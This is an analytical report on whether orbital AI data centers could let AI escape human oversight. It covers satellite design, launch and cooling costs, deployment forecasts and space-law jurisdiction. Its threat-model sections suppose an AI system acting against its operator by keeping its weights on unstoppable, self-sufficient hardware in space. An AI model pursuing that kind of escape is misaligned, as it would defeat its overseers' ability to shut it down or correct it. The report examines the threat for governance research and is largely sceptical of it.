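# Space infrastructure as a route for AI to escape human oversight

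## AI hardware off Earth and the argument that it could escape control

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a linked group of satellites, that runs computing jobs on AI chips. Teams in China and the United States have flown small ones since 2025, and several companies have filed plans for constellations of many thousands of satellites, in one case a million. Others hope to mine and manufacture on the Moon or the asteroids, where machines might one day build more machines from local material.

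These plans have raised the question of whether governments could oversee AI in space. Governments can regulate AI on the ground partly because companies, buildings and power lines stay within a country's borders. Inspectors can't visit a computer in orbit 500 kilometers up. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study from a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, mentions the mild version of the worry, in which AI developers exploit unclear jurisdiction over computers in space. In more serious versions, a government shields the developer, or an AI system keeps running after its operator has tried to shut it down.

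### The parts of a space system

A satellite consists of a payload, which does the satellite's main job, and a bus, which supports the payload with solar panels, batteries, radiators, thrusters, radios and a flight computer that keeps the satellite pointed the right way. In an orbital data center, the payload is a set of AI chips. These are normally separate from the flight computer, so an AI model running on them cannot control the bus unless the designers connect the two.

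Operators control the satellite from the ground segment, which consists of control centers, antennas and networks on Earth. They send up telecommands (instructions) by radio or laser, and the satellite sends down telemetry (temperatures, voltages, position) and the results of computing jobs. Low Earth orbit is the region below about 2,000 kilometers, and a satellite at 550 kilometers circles the planet in about 95 minutes. It therefore stays above any one antenna's horizon for about ten minutes at a time, a period operators call a pass. In Google's first exchange with an AI model on its own test satellite, Google sent the prompt up during a pass over a ground station, and the reply came down as the satellite flew over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*).

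Inter-satellite links make this timetable less restrictive. They pass data between satellites, now usually by laser, without going through the ground, so a telecommand can be relayed across a fleet to a satellite on the far side of the Earth. Forethought puts today's commercial links at 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers. Google hopes to reach 1 to 2 terabits per second by flying its satellites about a kilometer apart or closer.

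People will still control an orbital data center from the ground, however good the communication links become, and Forethought regards the ground segment as the weak point in its security. Putting chips in orbit keeps them out of reach of thieves and disloyal technicians, but it doesn't protect the uplink stations or mission control. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe by attacking the ground systems of one satellite company, Viasat.

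The last component of the system is launch. Every chip and solar panel now in orbit went up on a rocket, and no technician can go up to replace a dead chip. Forethought expects operators to accept chip failures as they happen and launch replacement satellites.

Google has chosen a dawn-dusk orbit for its computing satellites, a near-polar path that follows the line between day and night. The pull of Earth's equatorial bulge slowly rotates the plane of a tilted orbit. At an altitude of 550 kilometers and a tilt of about 98 degrees to the equator, the plane turns just under one degree a day, or 360 degrees a year, which keeps it aligned with the Sun. Without this rotation, the satellite would be crossing noon and midnight after three months. Solar panels in such an orbit are almost never in shade, so the satellite can do without heavy batteries, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher,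 a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). Forethought estimates that a panel there yields three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on Earth.

### What an AI model needs in order to run

A trained model is a file containing the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The size of the file is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up, so a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each fills 70 gigabytes, or 560 gigabits. A link of 1 gigabit per second can transfer that in a little over nine minutes, and a link of 100 gigabits per second in under six seconds. Copying a model to a satellite, or from one satellite to another, is therefore much easier than launching the hardware.

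The hardware needs chips with enough memory to hold a model's weights and enough speed to compute with them, and the chips need power. One H100, an Nvidia chip common in data centers, draws up to 700 watts. Nearly all of that turns into heat, which a satellite can lose only by radiating infrared light from large panels, because there is no air or water in orbit to carry it away. The area of a satellite's solar panels and radiators therefore limits how much computing it can do, whatever chips it carries.

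Running a finished model (inference) is much easier to spread over many satellites than training a new one. Each request to a running model is independent of the others, so a single satellite can answer it. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step, which creates far more traffic than present inter-satellite links can carry. Forethought concludes that orbital data centers will probably run only inference, at least early on.

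### What has flown, and what companies plan

China's Three-Body Computing Constellation came first. According to *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (戴, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the news site Zhejiang Online, Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, started the project, and its first twelve satellites went up on May 14, 2025. All twelve carry computing payloads and inter-satellite links, and the most powerful can perform 744 trillion operations per second. The satellites have run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but they mostly process data from space. Ground stations receive less than a tenth of the useful data that conventional satellites gather, so the lab processes it in orbit and sends down only the results. One model checks images for cloud while the satellite is taking them, and stops and reschedules the task if there is too much.

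In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one H100 chip. The next month the company used the chip to run Gemma, a small open model from Google, and to train nanoGPT, a miniature language model that programmers use for teaching.

Google's own satellite, the prototype for its Project Suncatcher, followed on October 1, 2026. It is the size of a refrigerator and holds four TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for its data centers. At the end of the month came what Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, calls the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit, a haiku by the model Gemma 4. The satellite generates at most one kilowatt, and for that reason, Stanciuc reports, it can run only one of the four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes. (NPR, on launch day, gave 15 minutes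 and put the limit down to heat.)

A Chinese launch on July 24, 2026 has more bearing on control, because one of its two satellites carries a model that Zhejiang Lab built to run the satellite itself, along with a graphics processor from the Chinese chipmaker MetaX. 蒋, 宁 and colleagues (2026) write in *三体计算星座*, a China Youth Daily article, that the model manages how tasks are carried out, data is processed and instructions are issued, so that the satellite can look after its own condition and plan its own work. The designers have therefore connected the AI to the satellite's bus. The lab still has a control hall in Hangzhou, where a large screen shows the constellation's positions and telemetry.

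The planned systems are much larger. SpaceX has filed with the US Federal Communications Commission for up to 1 million data-center satellites, and Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin has filed for 51,600, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (2026). Starcloud has proposed up to 88,000. SpaceX's satellites, called Starmind, are to carry Kyber Galaxy, an Nvidia system that fits 72 of the company's newest AI processors into a third of their usual space. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*, gives 2027 for the first launch, but SpaceX had earlier told investors to expect deployment in 2028 at the earliest. Google intends to test two linked satellites in 2027 and eventually to fly clusters of satellites with dozens of TPUs on each. Zhejiang Lab wants 1,000 satellites. How much of this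 gets built depends above all on the cost of launch. Current hardware is also far from the scale used in Forethought's cost comparison, which is for one gigawatt of computing, a million times the power Google's prototype can generate.

### Three meanings of "escape"

People who speak of AI escaping into space may mean that it would be outside legal jurisdiction, outside effective control, or self-sufficient. A machine can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

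Legal jurisdiction is a state's right to make and enforce rules for a machine and the people who run it. In 1964 Radio Caroline began broadcasting to Britain from a ship anchored just outside British waters, where British broadcasting law did not apply. The station's owners could still turn off the transmitter whenever they liked, and the crew relied on food and fuel from the shore.

Effective control is the practical ability to make a machine stop or change what it does. The satellite company Intelsat lost effective control of its communications satellite Galaxy 15 in April 2010, when it stopped responding to commands with its transmitter still on. For eight months, the satellite drifted along its orbit past other companies' satellites. Nobody doubted who owned it or which country's law applied. The loss of control was temporary because the satellite eventually lost its lock on the Sun,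 which drained its batteries and made its electronics restart, and Intelsat then regained control.

Off-Earth machines are self-sufficient if they can keep running, and replace what breaks, without supplies from Earth. No machine in space can do this today. A factory on the Moon that made all its own spare parts, including chips, from lunar soil would need nothing from Earth. It would still be entirely under human authority if a state registered and inspected it, and if it shut down whenever its operator sent the command.

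### Who would be escaping

It also matters who is trying to escape, and from whom. An operator that wants to avoid regulation still wants to control its satellites. It only needs to escape the jurisdiction of some rule about testing, safety or content, and it will keep buying chips and launches on Earth and selling its services there.

A state might also shelter an operator from other states. The satellites would be under that state's law, but its government would choose not to enforce it, or would refuse to act when other governments complained. Governments can put pressure on satellite companies. *Space race or space divide*, an opinion piece in The Space Review about poorer countries' dependence on foreign satellites, reports that commercial operators stopped selling images of the conflict region under pressure from the US government during the fighting between Iran and the United States.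 A sheltering state would not apply that kind of pressure.

The remaining candidate is an AI system acting against its operator. Laws bind people and companies, so jurisdiction affects software only through them. To escape, such a system would need its weights on hardware that its operator could not switch off and that no government or rival company could disable. To outlast that hardware, it would also need to be self-sufficient, because people who had lost control of a fleet of satellites would presumably stop sending it spare parts. One case can also lead to another. For example, an operator might move to a permissive state to avoid safety rules and then lose control of the AI it had taken there.

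### The argument in five premises

Put as strongly as its parts allow, the argument runs as follows.

1. Much AI hardware will be off Earth. Companies will place a substantial share of the world's AI computing in orbit or beyond, and perhaps mines and factories as well.
2. The law will not reach it. No state will have both the legal authority over these machines and the duty or the will to use it.
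3. Nobody could watch or stop it. Outsiders could not tell what the computers were doing, and neither the operator nor anyone else could reliably shut them down, whether by telecommand or by force.
4. It could last without Earth. The machines could keep running for as long as an AI needed them, and in the end make their own replacements.
5. An AI would gain more there than on Earth. A system that wanted to avoid human control would do better in space than it would by hiding in, or spreading through, the far larger stock of computers on the ground.

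Conclusion: space infrastructure gives AI a route out of human oversight that it would not otherwise have.

Some versions of the conclusion need fewer premises. The version in which an operator avoids regulation depends mainly on the first two, and the fourth is irrelevant because the operator means to keep trading with Earth. The version with a sheltering state needs a narrower form of the third, that other governments are unable or unwilling to interfere with satellites under that state's protection. The version in which an AI acts against its operator doesn't need the second premise but needs the other four. Four independent premises, each with an even chance of being true, would all hold only one time in sixteen, but these four are connected. For instance, factories that could supply a data center without Earth would make space a better refuge, so evidence for the fourth premise is also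 some evidence for the fifth. The third and fourth are linked too, because if nobody can switch off a fleet of satellites but the satellites will wear out in five years, people can wait, provided that the AI can do no great harm in the meantime.

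## Whether AI computing will move to orbit

The first premise, that much AI hardware will be off Earth, is mainly a forecast about cost. Companies will move a substantial share of their computing to orbit only if powering chips on satellites proves cheaper or quicker than powering them in data centers on the ground.

### Why companies want to build there

Above the atmosphere, a surface facing the sun receives 1,361 watts per square meter, compared with roughly 1,000 on the ground at noon on a clear day. Forethought estimates that a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit also generates power about 95 percent of the time, while a panel at a good site on Earth averages around 30 percent of its rated output because of night and weather. Together, the stronger light and longer hours explain why a panel in orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one on the ground.

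Data centers run day and night, so solar power on the ground needs batteries or a backup source, which adds to its cost. Forethought estimates that an off-grid solar farm costs $20,307 for each kilowatt it can supply around the clock, with batteries making up 69 percent of that. A farm that uses a gas turbine in bad weather costs $5,590 per kilowatt. In orbit, the solar hardware for the same kilowatt costs $1,198, but it weighs 17.56 kilograms and has to be launched. At Forethought's figure for today's launch price, $1,500 per kilogram, the total is about $27,500. Forethought puts the break-even launch price for solar power in space at about $250 per kilogram, which would bring the total to $5,588, almost exactly the cost of the gas-backed farm.

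Some developers care more about time than money. A new data center can wait up to five years for a grid connection in many parts of the United States, and an industry tracker cited by Forethought estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects by mid-2025. A satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies, and one approval can cover a whole fleet. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that on November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission licensed up to a million of SpaceX's Starmind satellites, with deadlines that run to 2040. But Elon Musk's AI company xAI brought its Memphis data center online in 122 days with its own gas generators, and Forethought doesn't think permits or grid queues are currently a binding limit on building on the ground.

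### What a gigawatt costs on Earth and in orbit

Forethought's cost model compares six ways of building one gigawatt of computing and running it for five years. The chips and servers cost $25.6 billion in every case, so only the remaining costs depend on location.

| Location and power supply | Total ($ billion) | Chips and servers | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid | 37.6 | 25.6 | 12.0 |
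| Earth, own solar with gas backup | 36.8 | 25.6 | 11.2 |
| Earth, off-grid on batteries | 42.5 | 25.6 | 16.9 |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | 48.2 | 25.6 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | 35.0 | 25.6 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | 30.3 | 25.6 | 4.7 |

On Earth, "everything else" covers the power supply, cooling, buildings, land and permits, plus five years of energy bills, staff and taxes. In orbit it covers solar panels, radiators, the satellite's bus and structure, and launch. Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of these items because nobody can replace a chip that fails in orbit. It spreads the cost of a building on Earth over 20 years but writes off a satellite in five.

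Launch is the largest of the orbital costs. Forethought expects 1,095 flights of Starship, SpaceX's new heavy rocket, to lift about 4 gigawatts of computing. If each flight carries 150 tonnes, that is 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, or 41 kilograms per kilowatt. Launching one gigawatt at $250 per kilogram would cost about $10 billion, or $14 billion with the 38 percent added, which is well over half of the $22.6 billion in the table. At today's price of $1,500 per kilogram, launch alone would cost more than $60 billion.

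The cheaper orbital cases save money partly because they assume lighter servers, 17 percent lighter than those on the ground in the $100 case and 54 percent lighter in the $50 case. Even so, the best orbital case costs only a fifth less than a grid-connected data center, because chips make up two-thirds of the data center's cost and their price is the same anywhere. A company already short of power might well move for a saving of that size, but one with a working site and a grid connection would have much less reason to.

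### How reuse lowers the cost of launch

Starship's two stages are a booster, called Super Heavy, and an upper stage, called the ship, which continues to orbit. Forethought assumes that SpaceX spends $60 million to build a booster and $30 million to build a ship, plus up to $5 million on each flight for fuel, refurbishment and operations. Reusing a stage spreads its construction cost over more flights.

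| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Construction cost per flight | Operations per flight | Payload | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $90 million | $5 million | 200 t | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $36 million | $5 million | 180 t | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $9 million | $5 million | 150 t | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $3.6 million | $4 million | 150 t | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $0.9 million | $2 million | 150 t | $19 |

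The payload shrinks as reuse increases because a stage that lands has to keep some fuel for landing. Most of the saving comes from the first few flights. In the cost model, the $100 case needs only ten uses of each stage, and the $50 case needs 25. SpaceX has reused one of its smaller Falcon boosters 33 times, and about 15 reuses is typical. The company has no such record with upper stages, which return at orbital speed. Starship's heat shield has to survive more than 1,400°C without needing expensive repairs, and Musk has called this the rocket's biggest remaining problem.

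The table gives SpaceX's own launch costs, but other companies will pay whatever SpaceX charges. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study of spacecraft constraints from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives Falcon 9's list price as $74 million for up to 22 tonnes, or about $3,360 per kilogram. That is more than twice the figure Forethought uses for today's launch cost. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, estimates that Starship could cost SpaceX about $60 per kilogram after ten uses of each component. If SpaceX kept a 75 percent margin, the highest estimate of its current margin, customers would pay nearly $250 per kilogram. Computing in orbit could then be cheap for SpaceX but cost its customers more than computing on Earth. Forethought thinks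 SpaceX's nearest competitors are three to five years behind.

The Google team also projects the launch price from SpaceX's history. The company's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. The projection starts with Falcon Heavy, which cost about $1,800 per kilogram when SpaceX had launched some 400 tonnes. Launching another 370,000 tonnes would double the total nearly ten times, and ten cuts of 20 percent would leave about 11 percent of the original price, or $200. This would take about 1,800 Starship flights, an average of 180 a year until 2035. With 70 percent fewer flights, the price would still fall to $300. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the starting point. It also assumes that a trend set by one family of rockets will continue with a very different one.

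### Getting rid of the heat

Many critics regard cooling as the fatal problem. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a Brookings Institution commentary, cites a calculation that a single orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators. The physics is simple enough to check. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and Forethought gives the net heat that a flat white panel loses from its two faces, per square meter, as

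P = 2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(AS + σT_E⁴)

The first term is the heat that the panel emits, where ε is its emissivity (0.92, where 1 is a perfect radiator), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and T is its temperature in kelvins. At 20°C, or 293 kelvins, the panel emits 770 watts. The other terms are the heat that it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. In these, α is the fraction of sunlight that the paint absorbs (0.09), S is the strength of sunlight, F is the share of the panel's view that the Earth fills (a quarter), A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3), and T_E is the temperature at which the Earth radiates (253 kelvins). The absorbed heat adds up to 137 watts, which leaves a net loss of 633 watts.

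A 100-kilowatt satellite therefore needs 100,000 ÷ 633, or about 158 square meters of panel, which is a square 12.6 meters on each side. A Starmind satellite, whose computers are to draw 175 kilowatts on average, would need about 276 square meters, slightly more than a tennis court. Hotter panels can be smaller. At 40°C, each square meter loses 866 watts, so the 100-kilowatt satellite needs only 115 square meters. The chips limit how hot the panels can run, because they slow down at about 85°C and the coolant has to be well below the temperature of the chip.

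The formula slightly overstates the panel's cooling because it assumes that the panel absorbs only 9 percent of the Earth's infrared glow, as it does of sunlight. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, and Turyshev uses the emissivity for that term. With this change, the panel loses about 585 watts and the satellite needs 171 square meters. However, Forethought also assumes that one face of the panel is in full sunlight. Keeping the panel edge-on to the Sun would improve cooling by more than the correction reduces it.

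Tokos does not say how large a data center the 2.15 million square feet would serve. At 633 watts per square meter, that area would cool about 126 megawatts, so it is roughly what one would expect for a large facility. A constellation would split the area among about 1,260 satellites of 100 kilowatts each.

The weight of the radiators is a more serious problem than their area. Those on the International Space Station, a 1990s design, shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so cooling 100 kilowatts would take 7.7 tonnes of radiators. Forethought expects carbon-fiber panels to shed 175 watts per kilogram, cutting the weight to about 570 kilograms, but nobody has flown such panels at this scale. If radiators did not improve, one gigawatt of orbital data centers would cost over $8 billion more with launch at $250 per kilogram, and $3.5 billion more at $100. At $100, the extra cost would exceed the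 $2.6 billion advantage that orbit would otherwise have over the grid. Poor radiators would therefore delay when orbit becomes competitive, but they wouldn't make orbital data centers impossible.

### Why orbit suits running models better than training them

Suppose a group of satellites trains a model with 70 billion weights, each satellite holding a full copy and processing different text. After every step, the satellites have to combine their corrections to all the weights, about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A 100-gigabit-per-second link, the fastest kind now on sale, needs 11 seconds to send that much. At 10 terabits per second, the capacity that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider necessary, it takes about 0.11 seconds. Training repeats this exchange many thousands of times, and expensive chips sit idle during each one. A model too big for one satellite would also have to pass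 intermediate results between satellites within each step.

Present links between satellites are slow because the satellites are far apart. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the power that arrives falls with the square of the distance. In the Google team's example, a 5-watt laser aimed at a satellite 5,000 kilometers away lights up a circle at least 95 meters in radius, and the receiving telescope collects 1.6 millionths of a watt. The fast optical equipment in ground data centers needs more than a hundred times as much, so Google wants to keep its satellites close together. Its example has 81 of them within a kilometer of a central satellite, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. In a laboratory test, the team sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a short gap. The satellites that Google wants to link in 2027 will have to do this while holding formation.

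Other designers avoid long links. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a single long satellite with chips half a meter apart, connected by copper links that carry 800 gigabits per second. Starcloud eventually wants to dock modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central spine, which would require assembly in space on a scale nobody has attempted.

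Running a finished model needs far less communication between satellites than training one. Heffernan estimates that each Starmind satellite would hold about 70 of Nvidia's newest processors, with enough memory for a very large model, so it could answer requests on its own. Radiation errors are also less of a problem. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested their chip with a proton beam and estimate that in orbit it would make an undetected error about once in three million requests. They consider this rate probably acceptable for answering users, but say the effect on training needs more study.

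The connection to the ground also limits orbital computing. Turyshev estimates that a 200-gigabit-per-second laser downlink would average about 26 gigabits per second after allowing for cloud, pointing losses and the fact that a satellite is in view of a ground station only a fifth of the time. At that rate, a one-megawatt satellite running at 80 percent of capacity could exchange 14.8 gigabytes with the ground for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Turyshev concludes that interactive services closely tied to storage on Earth are poor candidates for orbit. Chatbots are probably an exception because text is compact. A 700-watt chip writing 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second at four bytes each would send down only about 20 megabytes per kilowatt-hour. Work that involves video or a company's stored files would come much closer to the limit.

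### Where the estimates disagree

Turyshev is more skeptical than Forethought, though the two largely agree about weight. Turyshev's range is 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, which includes the 41 implied by Forethought's figures. The disagreement comes from what a satellite costs to build. Turyshev's test for whether orbit can compete is

(L + B) × m ≤ C

where L is the cost of launch per kilogram, B the cost of building the spacecraft per kilogram, m the mass per kilowatt, and C the cost of a data center on Earth per kilowatt, without its chips. With m at 40 and C between $10,000 and $40,000, launch and construction together must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Cheap launch is therefore useless if the spacecraft itself costs thousands of dollars per kilogram.

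Forethought assumes prices much closer to those of mass-produced consumer hardware. It puts solar equipment at $68 per kilogram ($1,198 for 17.56 kilograms). SpaceX, which launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025, has the best chance of reaching such prices, but the margin for error is small. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an extra $65 per kilogram in construction costs adds $2.6 billion per gigawatt, enough to cancel the $100 case's advantage over the grid.

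Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reach a hopeful result partly because they compare fewer costs. Their example is a Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kilograms and generates about 28 kilowatts for five years. At $200 per kilogram, launching it costs about $810 per kilowatt-year, while American data centers pay $570 to $3,000 for the same amount of electricity. This comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite. The satellite is also designed for communications, so it carries none of a data center's servers or large radiators and weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt, half the estimate in the other two studies. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, the launch cost doubles to $1,640 per kilowatt-year, which is still within the range for electricity on Earth. The team says this isn't a full economic analysis.

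Tokos objected in June 2026 that investors had valued SpaceX partly on orbital data centers for which there was no clear technical proof of concept. Google's prototype has since run a model in orbit, but only in short bursts on a single chip, which is little evidence that a satellite could cool 175 kilowatts around the clock. Tokos also worries about competition, since SpaceX's rivals in satellite internet, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, already depend on its rockets. The same dependence in orbital computing would raise other companies' costs. It also gives SpaceX a reason to build early, and Forethought thinks the company might accept losses at first to secure the market while it has the only cheap heavy rocket. Orbital computing could therefore grow before it is cheaper than computing on the ground.

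### Starship's progress

Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, on its fourteenth flight. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the mission lasted nearly two orbits, less than planned, and that one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the ship's six shut down early. The fifteenth flight, on November 13 and 14, was more successful. After about 22 and a half hours, the launch tower's arms caught the returning ship for the first time (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). Each flight released 26 of the new Starlink V3 satellites.

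SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster on the fifteenth flight, but low fuel cut short its return burn and it came down in the Gulf of Mexico, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026). SpaceX has caught boosters on earlier flights and flown two of them again. It has not yet caught both stages from a single flight, and no ship has flown twice. The $93 row of the reuse table requires ten flights from each stage, so SpaceX is still some way from reaching it.

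Starship would also need to launch much more often. Its last two flights began 46 days apart, a rate of about eight a year. American regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought estimates could lift about half a gigawatt of computing if they carried nothing else.

### Slow and fast deployment

Forethought describes two scenarios, both assuming that AI does not transform the economy first. In the slow one, Starship suffers many setbacks and becomes rapidly reusable only in mid-2030. By 2031, SpaceX has 18 ships, each flying every six days. That makes 1,095 launches in the year and about 4 gigawatts of computing in orbit, while forecasters expect perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030.

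In the fast scenario, Starship begins deploying Starlink V3 satellites in 2026, which has already happened, and becomes rapidly reusable by 2027. SpaceX builds two more factories, has at least 48 ships by early 2028 and makes more than 10,000 launches that year. Up to 100 gigawatts of computing are running in orbit by the end of 2030. This scenario would require the launch rate to rise more than a thousandfold within about two years, and the launch limits to change. At Forethought's price, the chips and servers alone would cost $2.56 trillion. Forethought also expects chip production to become a tighter limit than rockets.

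In August 2026 Musk was aiming for 10 gigawatts of Starmind satellites by the end of 2027, with the first launches early that year, according to the Russian-language report *SpaceX готовит «звездный разум»* (Васин, 2026). At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, that would take about 2,700 Starship loads, or more than seven flights a day throughout 2027.

### How much computing could be in orbit by 2030 and 2035

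If SpaceX made all 145 permitted flights every year from 2028 through 2030 and used every one for computing, it could put about 1.5 gigawatts of computing into orbit. It also has internet satellites to launch, so a realistic figure for the end of 2030 is between a few tenths of a gigawatt and 1.5 gigawatts. Heffernan reports that the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centers to use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 108 gigawatts. Orbit would then have roughly 1 percent of the total or less. Something like the fast scenario could still happen, but only if SpaceX starts flying the same ships repeatedly during 2027.

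The range for 2035 is much wider. If all of Google's 1,800 flights carried computers, they would put about 9 gigawatts in orbit. Launching the slow scenario's 4 gigawatts every year from 2031 to 2035 would put up 20 gigawatts. If SpaceX doubled the amount each year, the total would pass 120. That last case needs chip factories, rocket factories and launch permits to keep pace with one another for five years, so 10 to 20 gigawatts seems a better guess, with 100 as a serious possibility. Even if data centers on Earth stopped growing in 2030, which is very unlikely, 20 gigawatts would be about 16 percent of the world total. Forethought is more optimistic and thinks it credible that much or even most of the new computing built during the 2030s could go to space.

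The first premise is therefore probably false for 2030 and uncertain for 2035. If AI computing does move to orbit, models will probably run there well before they are trained there, and the move will probably happen mostly through one company whose satellites and launches need American licenses.

Some versions of the argument do not require a substantial share of AI computing to move to orbit. One Starmind satellite could run a large model, and the first may fly in 2027 or 2028. An operator that wanted to serve a few customers from beyond a regulator's reach could begin with a handful of these satellites. An AI acting against its operator would need working hardware, however small its share of the world's computing. The hardware for these versions could be in orbit within a few years, long before orbital computing matters much to the AI industry.

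## Who has jurisdiction over a machine in space

The second premise is that the law will not reach AI hardware in space. This would be true if no state had authority over the machines, or if the state with authority were free to do nothing. The relevant United Nations treaties are the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Liability Convention of 1972 and the Registration Convention of 1975. They settle who has authority over almost every satellite, but contain little that would require a government to use that authority.

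### The Outer Space Treaty

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, bars states from claiming any part of outer space as territory. A country controls its airspace, but a satellite 500 kilometers up is outside every country's territory, so it doesn't come under a new government's law each time it crosses a border. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation and so stay over one spot. Other governments rejected the claim, and operators have used the orbit without the equatorial countries' permission ever since.

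No state has territory in space, but Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" there, even when private companies carry them out. Every company needs "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". International law doesn't normally hold a government responsible for whatever its companies do abroad, but if an American company breaks the treaty in orbit, the United States has broken it. The treaty doesn't define the appropriate state. According to *Space-based Data Centers*, an article on the Disruptive Competition Project's technology policy site, people usually take it to be the one where the operator is registered.

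Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage that a space object causes to other countries and their citizens if the state launched the object, procured the launch (arranged or paid for it), or provided the territory or facility for it. Under Article VIII, the state that has the object on its register keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space, and being in space does not affect who owns it.

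Suppose a company in Luxembourg buys a data-center satellite from a Californian manufacturer and has it launched from Florida. The United States is a launching state because the rocket left from its territory. Luxembourg probably is too, because its company bought the launch. The two governments agree that Luxembourg will register the satellite, which gives Luxembourg jurisdiction over it. Luxembourg must also supervise the company. If the satellite falls on a house in Brazil, Brazil can claim the full cost of the damage from either government.

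### Liability and registration

Under the Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight regardless of fault. For damage in space, it must pay only if the damage was its own fault or the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible". Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth* notes that governments have rarely used these rules. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris from its reactor over northern Canada. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and three years later the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

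The convention would be of limited use against an orbital data center. It defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or lost or damaged property. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026), an article for the International Bar Association, points out that the convention's drafters had physical damage in mind, while a data center is more likely to cause data breaches, interruptions to service or the loss of stored files. Nobody has tested whether the convention would cover a cyberattack that was run from a satellite and wrecked machinery on the ground. It also excludes damage suffered by a launching state's own citizens. Claims go from government to government, normally within a year. If negotiations fail, a three-member commission decides, but its decision is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound by it.

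Under the Registration Convention, each launching state keeps a register of its space objects and reports them to the UN. If an object has several launching states, they choose one to register it. The report gives the launching states, an identifying name or number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's "general function". It need not name the operator or describe the computers on board. Only a launching state can be the state of registry, which causes problems when a satellite changes owners.

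### The claim that orbit is a legal vacuum

Some lawyers think these treaties are out of date for orbital computing. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary by the data privacy specialist Vishal Sharma, describes a "Jurisdictional Mirage" in which the United States would have jurisdiction over a SpaceX satellite while Indian or European law applied to the personal data on it. A court could not seize the server, and the United States would have no treaty duty to enforce another country's privacy law. Sharma concludes that companies are building "Legal Ghost Ships" beyond the reach of any democratic audit or subpoena.

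*When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026), an article by the law firm Jones Walker in the National Law Review, argues that privacy and data laws rely on physical location to determine who governs, and that this no longer works in space. These laws apply according to where a company operates, where it processes data and where people suffer harm. In the firm's example, an American company processes Europeans' data in orbit while China and Russia claim jurisdiction whenever the satellite passes overhead. Some engineers see this separation from territory as a selling point. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (Naser, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of "sovereign or jurisdiction-neutral storage" among the shortcomings of edge computing on the ground.

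Articles VI and VIII answer most of this. Sharma accepts that the satellite in his example is under American jurisdiction, so his complaint amounts to saying that several countries' laws apply at once. Without seizing the satellite, an American court could order SpaceX, which has offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States, to hand over records or stop a program, and could fine the company if it refused. The satellite's passing over China and Russia would give them no claim, because under Article II they have no territory in space. Lupi and de Sá e Frade reply directly to the slogan, writing that orbital data centers are in a physical vacuum, "but not in a regulatory vacuum". The state of registry supplies the first layer of rules, on matters from licensing to sanctions, and other countries' laws may also apply.

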